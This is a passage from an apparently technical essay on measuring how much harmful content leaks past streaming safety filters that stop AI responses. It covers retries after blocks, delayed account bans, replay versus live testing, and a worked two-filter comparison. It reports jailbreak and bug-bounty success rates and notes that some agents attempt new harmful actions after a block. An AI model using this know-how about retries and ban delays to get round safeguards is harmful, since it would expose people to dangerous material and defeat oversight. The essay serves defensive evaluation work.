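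How much those early steps are worth depends on the user and the target. An expert gains very little from a crash caused by a published flaw, but a crash that reveals an unknown flaw may be the one part the expert couldn't do alone. A beginner may get almost all the value from the last steps. This is the earlier problem of unequal key points, and counting each of the 16 flags as one point doesn't solve it.

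AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 also fell between partial and complete success. It sometimes produced several steps of a long task but didn't reliably complete the task. A test that counts only complete tasks would score most of those attempts as failures. AISI called its findings interim and said it was still changing its attack, so they don't show how far a longer effort would get. It also warned against comparing the findings with its tests of other safeguards.

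A fallback model makes the leakage harder to attribute. When Opus 4.8 takes over a blocked run, it can continue from whatever the first model has built. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 flags working alone without safeguards, but it could score higher when it starts from a partly finished run. The tester has to grade the joint result, since that is what the user ends up with.

### What a user can do after a block

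Stopping one response or conversation doesn't by itself limit retries. In 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. Jackson (2025) reports in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’* that users could still edit and retry earlier messages in an ended conversation, or start a new one immediately.

In a bug-bounty programme that Anthropic ran with the testing company Gray Swan, participants could not go back to an earlier point after a block. The public part tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026, its participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They had found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and none that worked on most tasks.

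That is one success in 50,000 attempts or one in 500 hours. The hourly rate suggests that a small team could expect a success within a few months, although the rate per attempt makes the safeguards look nearly perfect. Neither rate describes a user who can return to the point just before a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could do that, with up to 400 turns per run, and it completed 5% of the short tasks on Fable 5. Its tasks and methods differed from the participants', so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the effect of retries alone.

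### Whether account bans and later review limit retries

Defenders of counting per response can reply that real users don't get unlimited attempts. A provider can review conversations afterwards and close the accounts of people who keep asking for forbidden material. If it does so quickly, each person makes few attempts, and the leakage per person stays close to the leakage per response.

Anthropic runs a system of this kind, called self-assessment, on a large part of its traffic. According to Business Today, Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding and can record the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. The user doesn't see the assessment, which can lead to an investigation but doesn't block anything.

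Business Today reports that self-assessment on Fable 5 identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both detection rates are measured against the classifier's flags, so they leave out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

Retries increase the chance of detection as well as the chance of a leak. If self-assessment had a 78% chance of catching each harmful conversation, independent of the others, only about 1% of users who had three such conversations would go unnoticed. But the chances aren't independent, because a user whose wording escapes the assessment once may escape it every time. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss people who deliberately try to avoid it.

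A ban helps more the sooner it comes. The table shows the chance that a user obtains a point before being banned, assuming that each attempt has a 5% chance of releasing it and that the user keeps trying until then.

| Chance that review flags an attempt | Account closes right after the first flag | Account closes 10 attempts later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 78% | 6% | 44% |
| 94% | 5% | 43% |

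Raising the detection rate from 78% to 94% barely changes the user's chance of getting the point, while delaying account closure by 10 attempts raises it from 6% to 44%. Even if each account were closed immediately, someone who went through ten accounts would have a 48% chance, although opening each one may take time and money.

Closing accounts automatically after a single flag would remove the delay, but many harmless users would lose their accounts. With a false-positive rate of 1% per conversation, someone with 100 harmless conversations would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider therefore has good reason to have people check the flags first or to wait for several flags, and the user can keep trying in the meantime.

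The detection rate can also be much lower than 78% when single answers look acceptable. In Glukhov and colleagues' biology test, the Llama-8B attack that combined acceptable answers set off an average of 0.03 flags in about six exchanges, or roughly one flag per 200. A provider that relied on those flags would have closed few accounts in time. A reviewer that reads whole conversations might do better, because the pattern may be clearer across several answers than in any one of them.

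Later review can find abuse on a large scale. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that in August self-assessment detected more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual exploitation linked to one customer, and that Anthropic then reported them to the authorities. The customer seems to have been able to make a great many requests before losing access, though the model may have refused many of them.

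Review also depends on the provider keeping a record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to models under a setting that turned off blocking and also stopped the system from recording flagged traffic or sending it to reviewers. Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts with another model. A tester could not have assumed any limit on retries for those users, because nobody was counting the flags.

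## Two filters scored by every method

Which of two filters ranks higher can depend on the measure. To see how, a tester can replay the same complete, unfiltered answers through each filter, cut each answer where that filter fires, and score the released text by every method described so far.

A tester who saves each filter's score after every token or chunk can try any number of thresholds without running the model or the filters again. If a specialist has marked the token at which each key point is complete, the tester can score the released text by counting the key points completed in it.

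Replay works because a stop can't change the text before it. Wang and colleagues formally define a streaming filter as one whose verdict on a token depends only on the user's request and the text up to that token. A filter therefore gives the same verdicts on a stored answer as it would have given live.

The replay has to split the text into chunks the way the live service does. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that a filter may behave differently when the same text is split differently.

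### A replay of generated video

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, used replay to compare filters on video. Their generator makes an 81-frame clip, about five seconds long, in seven chunks, and viewers see each chunk as soon as it is ready. An automatic labeller marked the harmful frames. Fifty people then checked 790 chunks. With arguable cases counted as harmful, they agreed with 96% of the labeller's alarms, and the labeller had caught 83% of the harmful chunks.

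In the table, the first two columns of figures cover 374 harmful requests, and the last covers 225 harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful frames shown, on average | Clips with none shown | Harmless clips stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 21.9% | 0% |
| Image classifier, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Image classifier, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 74.3% | 1.3% |
| Cheap filter that reads the generator's internal states | 6.61 | 71.1% | 4.4% |
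| Cheap filter, with a video model checking its alarms | 2.35 | 81.0% | 0.4% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 89.6% | 1.8% |

The faster image classifier kept more clips completely clean than the cheap filter, but let through more harmful frames on average. When the classifier failed, viewers saw about 36 harmful frames, compared with 23 when the cheap filter failed. The cheap filter also stopped more harmless clips, so the comparison is not quite fair.

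The share of clean clips depends on the generator too. With no filter, 82 of the 374 requests produced nothing that the labeller marked as harmful. Excluding those requests, the classifier kept 67% of clips clean and the cheap filter 63%.

The table's figures apply when the image classifier checks each chunk after viewers have seen it. Holding each chunk back until the check was complete also reduced the faster classifier's average from 9.36 frames to 7.27.

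A filter that read only the prompts did better than any of these and let nothing through. Every harmful request in this set named what was being asked for, which made the prompts easy to recognise.

Cao and colleagues fixed the random numbers behind each clip, so a stopped clip was exactly the beginning of the unstopped one. A single run of the generator was therefore enough to score every filter that only stops clips, at every threshold. When they ran three of these setups live, the results matched the replay to the last frame. The match was exact only on one model of graphics card, because tiny rounding differences between cards grow into different clips.

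Testers of a chat service rarely control its random numbers, so a live answer will usually differ from the stored one. Replay can still give the right averages if the stored answers are typical of what the model writes.

### When the stop changes what follows

A stored answer can't show what would have happened after a stop. If a fallback model takes over, its text is missing from the record. In a conversation, the user's next message may depend on where the previous answer broke off, so a tester can't simply replay the later turns.

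Retries are a partial exception. If a user sends exactly the same request again, the tester can store several answers to each request and replay them in order. If the user rewrites the request after each block, the tester needs to run a live test. Cao and colleagues tested a user who could send each harmful request up to four times. When the video model checked only the lightweight filter's alarms, the harmful frames shown per request rose from 2.53 on a single attempt to 8.28 over all attempts. When the video model checked every chunk, they rose from 0.91 to 2.34.

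For agents, how well replay works depends on whether a block ends the run. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested filters that score each action before an agent takes it, and they defined harm as an action that broke the rules of the test environment. Replay worked well when the filter ended the run at the first risky action. In one setting, it predicted harm in 3.9% of runs, compared with a live rate of 3.0%.

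Other filters refuse the action and let the agent try something else. A log made without the filter contains no refusals, so it can't show how the agent would respond to one. The table gives the share of runs with harm for two such filters, estimated from the same 7,200 logged runs.

| Method | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
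| Log, with every refusal counted as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log, plus reruns of the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Counting refusals as stops made both filters look safer than they were. Zhao and colleagues had set a 25% limit for approval, and the lenient filter would have passed by this method, but it failed the live test. They got much closer to the live results by saving the state of the environment before each high-scoring action and rerunning only the blocked runs from there. This took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both filters live.

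The log also has to record when the harm happened. For a filter that ends the run, Zhao and colleagues could guarantee a harm rate of at most 6.4% when the log marked harm step by step. That limit rose to 15.9% when the log recorded only whether a run had caused harm, because the harm might have come before the stop.

A filter can lead to failures that would not have happened without it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran each of 389 tasks in which someone attacked an agent twice, once with a filter and once without. Twenty-nine attacks succeeded only without the filter, and 22 only with it. Some of the 22 may be ordinary variation between runs, but a replay of the unfiltered runs would have missed all of them. A stricter filter did better, with 34 attacks succeeding only without it and 5 only with it.

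Ray also proves that more data doesn't solve the problem. Two agents can behave identically without a filter, and the filter can be equally accurate on both, yet one may stop safely after a block while the other tries a new harmful action.

### One hundred answers, two filters

This invented example uses single answers with no retries or fallback, so none of these problems affects it and replay is enough. A model has written 100 harmful answers of 400 tokens each. Every answer has ten key points, which are complete at tokens 50, 90, 130, 170, 210, 250, 290, 330, 370 and 400.

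Filter A stops 55 answers after 40 tokens and another 40 answers after 300 tokens, and misses 5. Filter B stops 88 answers after 60 tokens and misses 12. The user receives every token up to the stop.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 95% | 88% | A |
| Mean tokens released | 162 | 100.8 | B |
| Answers releasing at least half the points | 45% | 12% | B |
| Mean points released | 3.3 | 2.08 | B |
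| Answers releasing any point | 45% | 100% | A |
| Answers harmful with the filter off | 100% | 100% | Equal |

Filter A has the higher block rate because it misses fewer answers. But 40 of its 95 blocks come after the user has received seven of the ten points, and the block rate counts them the same as the 55 that come before the user has received anything useful.

Those 40 late stops also give A the higher mean number of tokens released. They account for 120 of its 162 tokens, while the 55 early stops add 22. A does better on the median, releasing 40 tokens to B's 60. It also stops 55% of answers within the first tenth, while B stops none that early. If the tester moved that cutoff from 40 tokens to 60, B would lead by 88% to 55%.

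B does better on mean points because most of its mistakes are small. Its 88 stops release one point each and its 12 missed answers release ten each, so its mean is (88 × 1 + 12 × 10) / 100 = 2.08. A's mean is (55 × 0 + 40 × 7 + 5 × 10) / 100 = 3.3.

B does worst on the share of answers that release anything, because it always stops ten tokens after the first point is complete. If that point were the entry code to someone's home, B would have failed on every answer and A on 45 of them.

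The number of points that count as a leak can reverse the ranking twice:

| Points needed to count as a leak | Filter A leaks | Filter B leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 100% |
| 2 to 7 | 45% | 12% |
| 8 to 10 | 5% | 12% |

Filter A is better if a single point is enough to cause harm or if only a nearly complete answer is useful, and filter B is better at every threshold in between, including the half-detail rule. If a tester publishes the result for only one threshold, the choice of threshold determines which filter appears better.

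The two filters have the same value in the last row of the first table because they guard the same model. An outsider who could read only the completed answers, and didn't know that all 100 were harmful, would estimate that 5% to 100% of the model's answers were harmful behind A, and 12% to 100% behind B. The model would seem slightly safer behind A only because A hides more of its answers.

### Fifty more tokens after each stop

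Now suppose the service delivers 50 more tokens after every stop, while the filters' decisions stay the same. A software error in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme similarly let through up to 128 tokens after a stop.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 95% | 88% |
| Mean tokens released | 209.5 | 144.8 |
| Answers releasing at least half the points | 45% | 12% |
| Mean points released | 4.8 | 2.96 |
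| Answers releasing any point | 100% | 100% |

A's early stops now release 90 tokens instead of 40, just enough to complete two points. Its late stops release eight points instead of seven, and B's stops release two instead of one. A no longer leads on the share of answers that release at least one complete point. Ten extra tokens would have been enough to remove that lead, because A's early stops came ten tokens before the end of the first point.

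Holding text back has the opposite effect. If the service delivered text 20 tokens behind the model and discarded the undelivered part at a stop, B's 88 stops would release 40 tokens each and no points. Only the 12 answers B missed would leak any points, compared with 45 answers for A. B would then also be the better filter on this measure, with no change to the classifier.

### How certain the ranking is

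With only 100 answers, luck could explain some of these differences. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is unreliable at this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations with 100 questions and found that the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when every result is the same, as it is for B, where 100% of answers release a point. They recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem and is available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian interval.

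| Measure, with 95% Wilson interval | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 95% (89–98%) | 88% (80–93%) |
| Answers releasing at least half the points | 45% (36–55%) | 12% (7–20%) |
| Answers releasing any point | 45% (36–55%) | 100% (96–100%) |

The two differences in content are far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in block rates is less clear because the intervals overlap. Both filters processed the same answers, so the tester can learn more by comparing the filters answer by answer, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends.

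Suppose the 5 answers that A missed are among the 12 that B missed. The filters then disagree on 7 answers, and A is right on all of them. If the filters were equally good, a split this uneven would happen 1.6% of the time. Now suppose they missed no answers in common. They then disagree on 17 answers, with A right on 12 and B right on 5, and equally good filters would produce a split at least this uneven 14% of the time. The block rates are 95% and 88% in both cases, so readers need the results for each answer to know which case they have.

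A result of zero needs particular care. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) cites a long-standing warning from medical statistics that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. If a filter leaks on a share p of answers, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 100 trials without a leak, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a leak. An interval that allows for error on both sides has a slightly higher upper end, 3.6% for 100 trials. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports such an interval, 0% to 2.9%, for several classifiers that raised no false alarms on 125 harmless queries.

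The formula also assumes the trials are independent. If the 100 answers came from only ten requests, and a filter tended to succeed or fail on all ten answers to a request, the 100 answers would provide little more information than ten independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 26%.

### Setting equal false-alarm rates

Everything in the worked example concerns harmful answers, so the comparison means little until both filters have the same false-alarm rate on harmless ones.

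To set that rate, the tester runs each filter over a large set of harmless answers and records each answer's highest score, because one score above the threshold is enough to stop a response. With 1,000 harmless answers and a limit of 1%, the tester sets the threshold at the score that only ten answers exceed. The tester then replays the harmful answers through each filter at that filter's threshold.

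The harmless answers should resemble what users ask for. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on curated harmless prompts. On real users' prompts, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it guarded. These detectors check prompts, but an output filter's threshold could fail in the same way.

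The set should also include harmless answers on dangerous subjects. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that these answers share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones.

Even with suitable answers, the rate can miss its target by chance. Cao and colleagues used 112 harmless clips to set a threshold that 1% of harmless clips should have crossed, but 3.5% of a separate group did (interval 1.4% to 8.7%). Testers should therefore measure the rate again on answers they didn't use to set the threshold, and they need to repeat this after updating the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that resetting the threshold on harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine cases of one test.

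A small set of harmless clips makes it hard to show that two filters are equal. Cao and colleagues had 225 harmless clips, so one stopped clip gives a rate of 0.4%, with an interval of 0.08% to 2.47%. They acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between two rates below 2%.

### What to report

An evaluation of a filter that stops responses should report:

- **The setup:** the model, the filter and its threshold, the chunk size, any delay between a flag and the stop, and any fallback.
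- **How each request ended:** a refusal by the model, a block before any text, a stopped response or a completed one.
- **What the user received:** the released tokens and key points for each answer, measured from the text as delivered, and the share of answers above several thresholds.
- **The same requests with the filter off**, or a range if nobody could run that test.
- **False alarms:** the measured rate on ordinary traffic and on harmless answers about sensitive subjects, with the size of each set.
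- **Retries and later steps:** how many attempts the user had, and whether the results come from replay or live runs. For agents, Ray also asks testers to state whether the agent can tell that a filter has blocked it, and to compare runs with and without the filter.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of independent requests, an interval for every rate, and an upper bound wherever the test found no leaks.
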